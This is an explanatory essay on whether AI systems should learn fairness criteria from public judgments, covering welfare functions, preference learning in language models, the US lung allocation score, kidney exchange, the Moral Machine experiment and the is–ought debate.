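# Should AI systems take their fairness criteria from what the public judges fair?

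## What is a fairness criterion learned from people's judgments?

A learned fairness criterion is a rule, fitted to people's recorded judgments, for ranking outcomes by fairness. Researchers show people pairs of outcomes, such as two ways of dividing a charity's food or a hospital's ventilators, ask which is fairer, and look for a formula that reproduces the answers. An AI system can then apply the formula to decisions those people never saw. The idea comes from welfare economics and social choice theory (the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences). Researchers have tried versions of it on accidents with self-driving cars, in the Moral Machine experiment, and on the allocation of donor organs.

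Someone who builds a system for handing out scarce goods has to decide how much a small gain to a badly off person counts against a larger gain to a comfortable one, and there is no standard answer to look up. Asking the public is appealing because it spares the designer this decision and seems less presumptuous than letting engineers make it. Critics reply that the public can be wrong, that majorities have interests of their own, and that turning a survey into a rule takes more decisions than people who use the method tend to notice.

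Much of the argument depends on the distinction between descriptive claims, which are about what is so, and normative claims, which are about what ought to be done or what is in fact fair. "Most people in Britain think a gain matters more when it goes to someone unhappy" is a descriptive claim, and a survey can show it to be false. A survey alone cannot refute the normative claim that such a gain does matter more, and getting from the first claim to the second takes a further argument. Layard and Oparina (2026) write at the start of *What is the public's social welfare function?* that how egalitarian a society should be is an ethical question without a scientific answer, but that politicians still need to know what the public thinks. They then call the weights they derive from public opinion "ethically grounded", which goes beyond description.

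A fairness criterion of this kind is learned from fairness judgments, which are people's views of which outcome is fairer for a group, as distinct from which outcome they want. A tenant can want the last vacant flat and still think the family next door has the better claim to it. Questionnaires can easily mix up the two. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from an experiment in which each participant took the role of one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Some participants had to say whether their own share was acceptable, others whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Participants who refused to swap might have thought their share was fair, or might just have been satisfied with getting a good one.

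### From judgments to a formula

The procedure starts by describing each outcome as a list of benefits, one number per person. In the outcome (9, 1), the first person gets 9 units of whatever is at stake and the second gets 1. This drastic simplification requires the numbers to mean the same thing for different people, which economists usually assume but cannot fully check. It also leaves out why people get what they get. Respondents may think the second person was promised more, needs the benefit more, or did all the work, but a formula that takes only the two numbers cannot account for that.

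Next come the comparisons, in which people say which of two lists is fairer or that they are equally fair. Then researchers look for a social welfare function, a formula that turns the benefits of everyone affected into one score for the whole outcome, whose scores agree with the answers. They rarely search among all possible formulas. A common choice is a family called the power mean:

W_p(u) = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p)

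Here u_i is the benefit to person i, n is the number of people, and p is the number to fit. With p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, so only the total matters, as in utilitarianism. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's benefits. Economists call this Nash welfare, and under it halving one person's benefit cancels out doubling another's. As p falls towards −∞, the score comes to depend only on the worst-off person, a position often linked to the philosopher John Rawls. Lower values of p give more weight to people who have little, while values above 1 reward inequality. As p rises towards +∞, only the best-off person counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the family to compare voting rules, describes that case as largely representing unfairness and includes it mainly because it belongs to the family.

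The restriction to power means has a principled reason. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, point out that power means, with weights for individuals where needed, are the only formulas that meet a short list of plausible conditions. One of those conditions, that multiplying everyone's benefits by the same amount never changes a ranking, is open to dispute. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) gives the example of triage, where a society that insists on equality in good times might accept giving the only ventilator to whoever gains most from it. If people do think this way, fitting a power mean to their judgments will not reveal it, because no power mean can represent that change.

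Suppose someone judges (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally fair. The plain average scores (9, 1) higher, by 5 to 4, and Nash welfare scores it lower, by 3 to 4, so this person's formula must lie between the two. This one judgment is enough to determine the whole formula. It fits p = 1/2 exactly, which gives (9, 1) a score of ((√9 + √1)/2)² = ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, the same as (4, 4).

The last step is to apply the fitted criterion to a new case. With p = 1/2, the outcome (16, 1) scores ((4 + 1)/2)² = 6.25 and (6, 6) scores 6, so the system picks the unequal outcome. As p approaches 0, the scores approach 4 and 6, and the system picks the equal one. The switch happens at a p of about 0.45, which is close to 1/2. If the respondent had rated (9, 1) equal to (3.8, 3.8) instead of (4, 4), the fitted p would have been about 0.4 and the system would have picked (6, 6). It seems unlikely that many people hold views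 about fairness precise enough to tell 3.8 from 4, yet that difference can change the system's choice in cases that nobody judged.

The fitting works well statistically. Pardeshi and colleagues proved that a learner can predict a decision maker's comparisons almost as well as the best power mean would, even when some of the recorded comparisons are wrong. If the relative weights of the people affected are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the learner must also work out the weights, it grows a little faster than the number of people. The guarantee assumes that the benefits are known and that new cases are of the same kind as the old ones. It covers only agreement with the decision maker, whose own judgments may be unfair.

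### One formula, many people

Layard and Oparina used a survey of a representative sample of 2,068 British adults, conducted by the polling firm YouGov in August 2025. Respondents rated the value of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point at different places on a scale from 0 to 10, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100 and each higher step rated against it. The median rating fell from 83 for the step from 3 to 4 down to 49 for the step from 9 to 10. From these ratings the economists estimated inequality aversion, α, which corresponds to 1 − p in the formula above. Their main estimate was 0.48, so p is about 0.52, very close to the value for the imaginary respondent with the square roots.

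Attributing one criterion to "the British public" requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many people's differing judgments into a single criterion. This is separate from the social welfare function, which combines benefits. Layard and Oparina chose a method that tracks the median, partly on the ground that the median voter's view should be decisive. They also applied the standard method, which tracks the mean, to the same respondents' answers and got an α of 0.62, or a p of about 0.38. The two methods' values of p fall on opposite sides of 0.45, so when the benefits in the earlier example are halved to fit a ten-point scale, the median-based criterion ranks (8, 0.5) above (3, 3) and the mean-based criterion ranks it below.

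The choice of whether to include confused respondents matters as much. A fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality (α = −0.10), compared with an α of 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Answers also varied with people's own circumstances, although they had nothing to gain from how they answered. α was 0.57 among people who rated their own lives at 3 or 4 and 0.14 among those who rated theirs at 10.

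The criterion can also depend on the form of the question. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction, including gambles in which they did not know what place in society they would occupy. Layard and Oparina compared the two studies on a scale where a rise from 2 to 4 was worth 100. A rise from 8 to 10 was worth more than 50 in their own data, but between 2 and 13 in the gambles. Ordinary dislike of risk could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it, since Cooper and colleagues found stronger aversion to inequality in society than to personal risk. In any case, a single published number makes the public's fairness criterion look more definite than it is.

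### How language models learn from comparisons

The same basic technique, fitting a score to people's comparisons, helped to make chatbots usable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they have people compare pairs of its answers and train another model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people choose. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person picking one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance, and if one is a point higher, it has about a 73% chance. Third, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. This is now one part of a longer training process, and the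 comparisons may come from another AI model instead of from people. That costs less but, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), can pass on the judging model's biases.

Annotators say which answer is better without listing benefits or mentioning p, and their views of fairness enter the score along with their taste in prose. But the process still combines their judgments by a particular rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, fitting a single reward model amounts, with enough data and a flexible enough model, to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer ranks high if it tends to beat an alternative drawn at random. This may be a good way to settle disagreements, but developers generally adopt it because it follows from the statistical method they use.

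Pooling people's judgments can hide the case for a compromise, as an example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows. Half the population values option A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0, and the other half values them in reverse. When everyone's comparisons are pooled, each pair of options splits evenly, so a reward model has no reason to rank the compromise, B, above A or C. If the two groups are kept separate, Nash welfare, which multiplies their values, picks B because 1/2 × 1/2 is greater than 1 × 0. Averaging their values would still produce a tie, since every option averages 1/2. Zhong and colleagues separate the statistical problem of learning what each group prefers from the choice of welfare rule, which they call normative.

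### What happens when nobody chooses a criterion

A developer might prefer simply to ask a capable model to be fair. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested roughly this approach in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. They had 20 language models each play the mayor of a small town and assign a series of jobs to twelve townspeople, played by smaller language models of varying ability. Townspeople earned a commission for every job they received, however well they did it. The researchers told each mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but did not specify how much of one to trade for the other.

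The researchers measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means everyone got the same number of jobs. The 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637. Handing out jobs at random scored 0.817, and a simple rule aimed at the best returns scored 0.250. Every model therefore struck a balance between equality and output that nobody had chosen, and distributed work less equally than random assignment did.

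The scores are imperfect evidence of the models' priorities. The recipients were software, and favouring able workers is a reasonable reading of "efficiently". Grok 4 scored 0.619 on fairness, well below the lottery, but its returns were only slightly higher (34.9 against 33.8), which looks more like poor allocation than a utilitarian outlook. The balance between fairness and output also changed with the wording of the prompt. Promising the models rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and usually reduced output somewhat.

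Newer models have defaults too, but these are not obviously consistent. Han and colleagues put models in the position of the pirates and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same divisions. Agreement ranged from 55% to 67%, and was 61% for GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested. The models were much more likely than people to call a division fair when nobody preferred someone else's share, and their approval fell more steeply when the guarantee was weaker. So models that distribute unequally as mayors can seem strict about fairness as recipients. The question's framing also changed the reasons they gave. This matters to the case for learned criteria because the realistic alternative to fitting a formula to public judgments is often an unwritten default that changes with the prompt.

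### Three uses of a learned criterion

Researchers can treat a fitted formula as a report of opinion, without using it to allocate anything. "The median respondent's α is 0.48" is then a descriptive claim, which can be inaccurate and should meet the usual standards for surveys. Pardeshi and colleagues similarly propose learning a welfare function to understand an official's past decisions.

A learned criterion can also serve as one input among others. Layard and Oparina imagine two policies of equal cost, one raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on the life-satisfaction scale and the other raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second helps more people, but the public's median weights are 100 for the lower gain and 50 for the higher one, so the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000. A minister could take this result into account and still choose the second policy because of a legal duty,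 an earlier promise or doubts about the survey.

In the most demanding use, an AI system optimizes the formula directly and does whatever scores highest. Researchers already design systems this way. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study a chatbot that must decide how many questions to ask a user before answering. Its guesses suit people with common tastes, so the more averse to inequality its objective is, the more it should ask. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) works out the best way to allocate a limited number of places under different values of the parameter. If a treatment programme has one place, worth 10 to one patient and 9 to another, the first patient is certain to get it at p = 1. Under Nash welfare each has an even chance, and when only the worst-off person counts, the second patient's chance rises to about 53%,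 which makes their expected benefits equal.

Optimization also magnifies mistakes. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor when developers fit a reward model can grow once a system trains hard against it, because a slight difference in score can change the system's behaviour a great deal. An error of 0.1 in p would be minor in a survey paper, and a minister might never notice it, but in a system that makes thousands of allocations a day it repeatedly changes who gets the place. The question of whether AI systems should take their criteria from the public is mainly about this use of a learned criterion.

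## Where have people's judgments been turned into decision rules?

Among the well-known attempts to build a decision rule from people's judgments, the US system for ranking patients waiting for donor lungs has gone furthest. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's allocation rules under federal oversight, scores every candidate for each available lung, and offers go out in order of score. The weights in that score came partly from a survey. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried related methods on food donations, kidney exchanges, car accidents and an investment game, mostly as demonstrations.

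### Two sets of weights for donor lungs

Until 2023 a computer sorted lung transplant candidates into 36 classes, and everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one. For lungs from adult donors, the classes depended first on distance, so a patient whose hospital was 249 nautical miles from the donor's ranked ahead of a patient at 251, however ill the second was. Within a class, most patients were ranked by a medical priority score from 0 to 100, which combined the urgency of their condition with their expected survival after a transplant. The rules included no figure for how many miles a point of medical priority was worth.

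In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred the policy's priorities from the rankings it produced, as one might infer a person's preferences from their choices. They fitted a formula that roughly reproduced the order of candidates in 6,466 rankings for adult donors' lungs from 2018, each with about 400 candidates. Each point of medical priority added 0.040 to a candidate's total, and each nautical mile subtracted 0.007. Twenty-five points of medical priority were therefore worth about 143 nautical miles, so a patient with a medical priority score of 45 would rank ahead of one with a score of 70 who was 150 nautical miles further away.

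Analysts convert these numbers to percentage weights by calculating how far each factor could move a candidate's total. Distances in the data ran up to 4,415 miles, enough to change the total by 30.9 points. Medical priority could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Proximity's share is 30.9 out of 38.4, or 81%. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network at the time, recalls in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that many people were "shocked" by how heavily distance counted.

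The 81% figure depends on including patients on the other side of the country. If the maximum distance were 1,000 miles, the same formula would give proximity a weight of about 48%, still the largest of any factor. The formula also departs from the policy it summarises. Under the old rules, a patient with a medical priority of 50 at 200 miles came before one with a priority of 90 at 251 miles. The fitted formula gives them 1.6 and 2.9 points, which reverses the order. The old rules ignored distance within a zone but let it decide the order between zones, and the formula averages the two. Stewart and colleagues warn that the weights they inferred may not be the ones policymakers intended.

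The network then asked people what the weights should be. From August to October 2020 it ran an exercise using the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare two considerations at a time and say which matters more and by how much. If urgency and distance were the only considerations, someone who thought urgency was three times as important would give them weights of 75% and 25%. With more considerations, the weights are the ones that best fit all of a person's comparisons. This exercise had six: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biological traits that make a patient hard to match, being a child, past organ donation, and ease of getting the lung to the patient, which the network calls placement efficiency and measures by distance. The lung committee, which drafts the network's lung policy, also did the exercise.

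| Source of the weights | Distance | Candidate's age |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules for adult donors, inferred from 2018 rankings | 81% | 4% |
| Lung committee's answers, 2020 | 9% | 26% |
| Transplant community's answers, 2020 | 10% | 22% |
| Score used from March 2023 | 10% | 20% |
| Score used since May 2026 | 15% | 18.9% |

The percentages understate the gap on age. When the donor was an adult, the old rules put patients aged 12 and over ahead of younger children, so the 4% counted against children. Participants wanted children to have priority.

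A system that learned its criterion from past allocations would therefore have given distance about eight times the weight that the transplant community thought it deserved. This is a problem for Pardeshi and colleagues' proposal to learn a welfare function from an official's past decisions. But the stated ideals were not necessarily better than the old practice. Lungs deteriorate outside the body, and someone has to arrange and pay for the flights. Minutes from OPTN (2020) show that staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, gave placement efficiency more weight than other groups did. Past practice can reflect real constraints that people easily forget when answering a survey, as well as boundaries that nobody would choose today.

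"The transplant community" was also a rather narrow group. Only 196 people answered, of whom about 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients (a category that included relatives and donors), and 5% described themselves as the general public or "other". Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. When someone asked about a second round, staff replied that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. That is reasonable for a technical subject, but the exercise cannot show what Americans in general think.

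### From a survey to a working score

Miller and Alcorn (2021) explained to the network's board in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that the committee used the answers to choose which sets of weights to simulate, rather than putting them straight into the formula. Committee members had given urgency about three times as much weight as survival after transplant, while several groups in the community had weighted the two about equally.

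The second round of simulations therefore compared an equal split with a two-to-one split in favour of urgency. With distance at 10%, there were 260 simulated deaths on the waiting list under the equal split and 231 under the two-to-one split, compared with 435 under the old rules. The share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant was 23.4% under the equal split and 23.7% under the two-to-one split. The committee adopted the equal split, which was closer to the community's answers than to the committee's own, although it led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list in the simulations. The two-year figures left out any later benefit, and the committee had by then decided to count expected survival over five years, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short.

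The resulting score is a weighted sum of a candidate's ratings on several attributes, each rated from 0 to 100. Urgency and survival after transplant each count for 25%, biological disadvantages for 15%, being under 18 for 20%, past organ donation for 5% and placement efficiency for 10%. A rating of 75.608 for urgency, for example, adds 18.902 points. The score is not a social welfare function, because it ranks individual patients rather than whole outcomes, but both can be used to decide whose claim comes first.

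The survey was about the weights, but the committee chose the scales that convert a patient's condition into a rating, and these can matter just as much. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) point out in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* that a patient likely to survive a year or more without a transplant gets less than a tenth of the urgency points, while one with a few days left gets all of them. On a straight-line scale, a patient with six months to live would get about half, so different people would get lungs even though the weight would still be 25%.

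UNOS's *Continuous distribution format provides a single, composite score for each match* records that the board voted unanimously for the score in December 2021. The score took effect on 9 March 2023. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* reports that, after a year, the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant had fallen by 29%. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the score caused the decrease, but the simulations had predicted a decrease.

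Patients with blood type O initially did worse under the policy. Their transplants fell from 308 to 276 between the periods compared in OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung*. In July 2023 it emerged that the simulations behind the policy had failed to screen out donors with incompatible blood types. OPTN changed the blood type scale that September, though a 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, still found disparities for these patients. Consulting people about their values would not have caught the error, which was a mistaken prediction of what the weights would do.

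The median distance lungs travelled also rose, from 193 to 344 nautical miles in the early data, and procurement organisations began to skip candidates more often and offer lungs out of sequence. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network, the Health Resources and Services Administration, linked this to the new score. The lung committee was unconvinced, because out-of-sequence offers had recently declined without any change of policy, and its simulations suggested that a heavier weight on distance might reduce transplants for children and short patients. Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025). When the vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine picked a 15% weight for placement efficiency with a revised distance scale, and three abstained.

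Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance to 15% as an emergency measure, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025). The other weights shrank in proportion, so urgency fell from 25% to 23.6%. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient organisation, is campaigning against the change together with the field's main professional society, and objects that the board acted before asking for public comment. The new weight on distance is still far closer to what the community asked for than to the old 81%, but the weights that came out of the consultation lasted only a little over three years.

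### Food deliveries and kidney exchanges

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked on a smaller problem with people who knew it well. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need, and the charity's dispatchers had to decide where each donation went. The researchers recruited about two dozen staff members, volunteers, food donors and representatives of recipient organisations, and asked them to compare pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty, access to food and how recently they had received a donation.

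The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever of the two represented them better. When a donation came in, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. The researchers chose this rule openly, whereas a single reward model ends up imitating it. They also asked participants how much each group's votes should count, and the charity's staff received the largest share.

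In the 2019 evaluation, which reran past donations, the system sent more food than the dispatchers had to places with greater need, without making the trips much longer. The exercise also made staff aware of inconsistencies in their own decisions. It is encouraging evidence that people can build a rule they recognise as theirs, but the two dozen participants already cared about the charity, which made them about as favourable a group as one could find. The evaluation also does not show that the charity came to rely on the system for its daily work.

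Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, used public judgments in a more limited way, to break ties in a kidney exchange. These exchanges help patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ann's donor matches Bob and Bob's donor matches Ann, they can swap. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants, and sometimes several combinations tie. Suppose Ann's pair could swap with Bob's or with Carol's, but not both. Two people get kidneys either way, so the number of transplants is no reason to prefer Bob or Carol.

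The researchers first asked members of the public which characteristics ought to matter, then built patient profiles from three of them: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Nearly 300 online participants chose between these imaginary patients, two at a time. A statistical model turned their choices into a score for each of the eight possible profiles. The young, healthy, light drinker scored highest, and the older heavy drinker with a history of cancer scored lowest. The algorithm then used the scores to choose among combinations of swaps that produced the same number of transplants.

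In simulations, patients with high-scoring profiles got kidneys more often and those with low-scoring profiles less often. The public's views could never reduce the number of transplants, because the algorithm used them only to break ties between plans that already achieved the maximum number. This is an attractive safeguard, but it does little to help a 70-year-old who repeatedly loses those ties. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend that any exchange adopt these particular scores.

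### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind, but its results are the hardest to imagine anyone using. The researchers put a game online in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to kill one of two groups of people or animals, and visitors chose which group to spare. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and estimated how much each characteristic of a group changed its chance of being spared.

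The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. Players also favoured people of higher social status, sparing executives more often than homeless people, and they spared criminals less often than dogs. It is hard to know how seriously to take these answers, because the players had chosen to visit the website, young men were heavily overrepresented, and the game showed them strangers' jobs and criminal records, which no driver would know.

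The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters: a Western one containing North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one consisting largely of Latin America. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. Players from countries with more economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters. A car that followed local opinion might therefore put a homeless pedestrian in greater danger in a more unequal country.

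Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) showed how to turn these data into a working rule in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used answers from 1.3 million players to fit a model for each player that scored outcomes by who lived and who died. Because a car could not run a million models in the moment before a crash, they averaged the models into one in advance. This averaging leaves people with unusual views very little influence. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome that the average model scores highest. The researchers proved that, under their statistical assumptions, a broad family of voting rules would agree on that choice.

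This too was a demonstration. A German ethics commission had already rejected choosing between potential victims by personal characteristics in 2017, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving does not allow a vehicle to weigh lives by such characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering human life. A German carmaker therefore could not lawfully build the Moral Machine players' preferences about age and status into a car.

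### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play a game for real money rather than compare imaginary patients or victims. In each game, four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players. After playing under two rules, they voted on which to use for another round.

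A simplified version with two players shows how the rules differ. One player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the other has 2 and contributes both, so the fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. Under equal division, each player gets 5.6. If the payout is proportional to the number of coins contributed, the richer player gets 8 and the poorer one 3.2. If it is proportional to the share of their coins that each player contributed, the richer player gets about 3.7 and the poorer one about 7.5.

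The researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote as real people had, then trained an AI system to find the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these players. This rule took account of how much players had to begin with, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. A majority of people in new groups preferred it to each of the standard rules, and it also beat rules that human referees applied.

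Players could vote for whichever rule they expected to pay them more, so their votes do not show what they thought was fair. When three of the four players start out poorer, a rule that favours poorer players has an obvious advantage. The system learned what people wanted for themselves, perhaps mixed with some concern for fairness. Koster and colleagues have since applied the approach to a game in which players can exhaust a shared resource, but it has remained a way of studying policies in the laboratory.

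### Who kept the final say

The lung score comes closest to an automatic decision, but people can still intervene. Transplant teams may decline an offer, and doctors who think a patient has been scored wrongly can appeal to a review board, except over the points for distance. The network's board can change the weights, and it did so against its expert committee's first recommendation. The 196 people whose answers helped set the original weights had no vote on whether to keep them.

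In the food project, the system was meant to give a dispatcher a list of recommended recipients to choose from. Freedman and colleagues left the most important decision to the existing algorithm, which put the number of transplants first, and they selected which of the public's suggestions went into the profiles. In Noothigattu and colleagues' design, nobody would have had a say at the moment of the crash, and in Germany the legislature settled the matter before any manufacturer could try. Players in the DeepMind experiments had a binding vote on which rule governed their next round, but they could not propose their own. Koster and colleagues wrote that they were not advocating a government in which AI makes policy without human involvement.

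## Does what people judge fair tell us what an AI ought to do?

In the lung network's 2020 exercise, the transplant community's answers gave a candidate's age 22% of the weight. Someone who concludes from this that the allocation score ought to give age about 22% is moving from a fact about 196 people to a claim about how patients should be treated. The conclusion may be right, but the survey alone cannot justify it. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap.

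### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem in 1740, at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality would make statements about God or human affairs with "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". Hume wrote that an "ought" expresses something new, so the writer should explain how it can follow from statements that do not contain it.

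Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads the gap between is and ought as a fairly modest point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain substantial matter that is absent from its premises. Likewise, nobody can derive an interesting conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but this doesn't show that hedgehogs are special. A definition can supply what the premises lack. "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor" once we add that no bachelor has a wife. If a definition similarly linked "most people judge it fair" to "it is fair", it would take us at least part of the way from is to ought.

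The English philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) made famous the separate question of whether such a definition is possible. Moore thought it a mistake to equate goodness with a property that science can study, such as being pleasant, and called this the "naturalistic fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the main argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", the meaning of the words would settle whether a pleasant thing is good, just as it settles whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question is open, so the words must mean different things. Whether something most people judge fair really is fair seems to be an open question too. Critics reply that "water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning, although water is H₂O. Philosophers still disagree about how much Moore proved.

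Much of the writing on AI also uses "naturalistic fallacy" for Hume's gap. The two are worth separating, because someone who entirely rejects Moore's view of goodness may still need to explain how a survey result leads to an "ought".

### The missing premise

The simplest argument for a learned fairness criterion has one premise:

1. Most people judge that X is fair.
2. Therefore, the AI ought to do X.

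This argument is invalid, because its premise can be true when its conclusion is false. Suppose most people in a town judge it fair to serve the mayor's relatives first. It does not follow that the town's AI system ought to do so. The argument becomes valid if we add a bridge premise, a normative claim that links what people judge fair to what an AI ought to do, such as "An AI ought to do whatever most people judge fair." But that premise implies that the town's AI ought to serve the mayor's relatives first, so anyone who objects to favouring them will reject the premise.

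A bridge premise of this kind combines two steps, from what people judge fair to what is fair, and from what is fair to what the AI ought to do. Either step could fail. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange, public judgments were used only to break ties, so even perfectly accurate judgments of what is fair would not have settled every decision.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that researchers only relocate the gap when they assume a normative framework and use data to fit its parameters. The power mean fits this description quite well. A larger survey can estimate p more precisely, but no number of respondents can show that a power mean is the right way to decide who gets a ventilator, because the choice of formula is itself a normative commitment. Still, relocating the gap seems less damaging than it sounds, since every argument about what to do needs a normative premise, including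 arguments that start from ethical theory. Once the premise is explicit, people can at least assess it.

### Should machines reflect observed human values?

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, accuse many AI designers of trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". Their simplest example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They consider repairing such arguments by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values, but call that premise "unacceptable on its face". Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.

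Kim and colleagues argue that if a designer keeps bad examples out of the training data, the machine's norms come from the principles the designer used to choose the data. They mention a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching considerate pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had picked a suitable crowd, and that choice required an ethical judgment the wheelchair did not learn from the pedestrians.

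The cheating example is a stronger objection to copying what people do than to learning from their fairness judgments. People who cheat often think cheating is wrong, so a system fitted to their judgments could be better than one fitted to their behaviour. Slavery is a much harder case for learning from judgments, because many people in slave-owning societies judged it acceptable.

Kim and colleagues make a related point about the Moral Machine. They see no fallacy in using its data to summarise a culture's preferences. But suppose the culture assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority. A car that followed the culture's preferences would put those people in greater danger. The Moral Machine's designers could answer that their scenarios never mentioned ethnicity, but leaving it out is also an ethical choice. The data would then describe the culture inaccurately, and nobody would have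 checked the remaining preferences.

This shows that the designers cannot claim merely to be reporting what people value, but it does not show that they acted wrongly. They could state openly that ethnicity must not count and that public judgments should decide the rest. In the journal version, *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) raise a difficulty for this sort of compromise: the is–ought gap remains for any norms the system learns within the designers' limits. That seems right, so the designers need a bridge premise for whatever they leave to the public.

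In the journal version, Kim and colleagues also concede that a general premise about machines having our values would make the inference work. They write that the original problem then returns "at a deeper level", because one can ask what facts justify the premise. But by their own argument, facts alone could not justify this premise or any basic moral principle. Their proposal to test an AI's actions against principles from ethical theory therefore needs some defence other than facts, and people who favour learned criteria can try to give one too.

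### Promises, votes and unstated premises

Some philosophers deny that a bridge premise is always necessary. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with the fact that Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In ordinary circumstances, saying this is making a promise. To promise is to take on an obligation, so Jones is obligated to pay. Other things being equal, people ought to do what they are obligated to do, so Jones ought to pay. Searle claimed to have added only facts about the circumstances, facts about English, and truths that hold by definition.

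Pigden thinks Searle's argument proves less than it seems to. Drawing on an objection from the philosopher R. M. Hare, he holds that it shows only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising, much as a chess player in check ought to get out of check according to the rules of chess. Whether Jones morally ought to follow those rules is a further question. Searle considered a similar objection, that an anthropologist could follow all the steps and conclude only that "according to them" Jones ought to pay. He answered that a parallel argument about what people say does not make the original one invalid.

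Even if Searle is right, this does little to support learned criteria, because answering a questionnaire, unlike making a promise, does not normally place anyone under an obligation. If a company had promised to adopt whatever criterion a public panel chose, it would be obligated to do so, but the obligation would come from its promise and would exist whether or not the panel chose well. Similarly, the lung network's members had to follow the new score because the board had voted for it, not because of the 196 people's answers.

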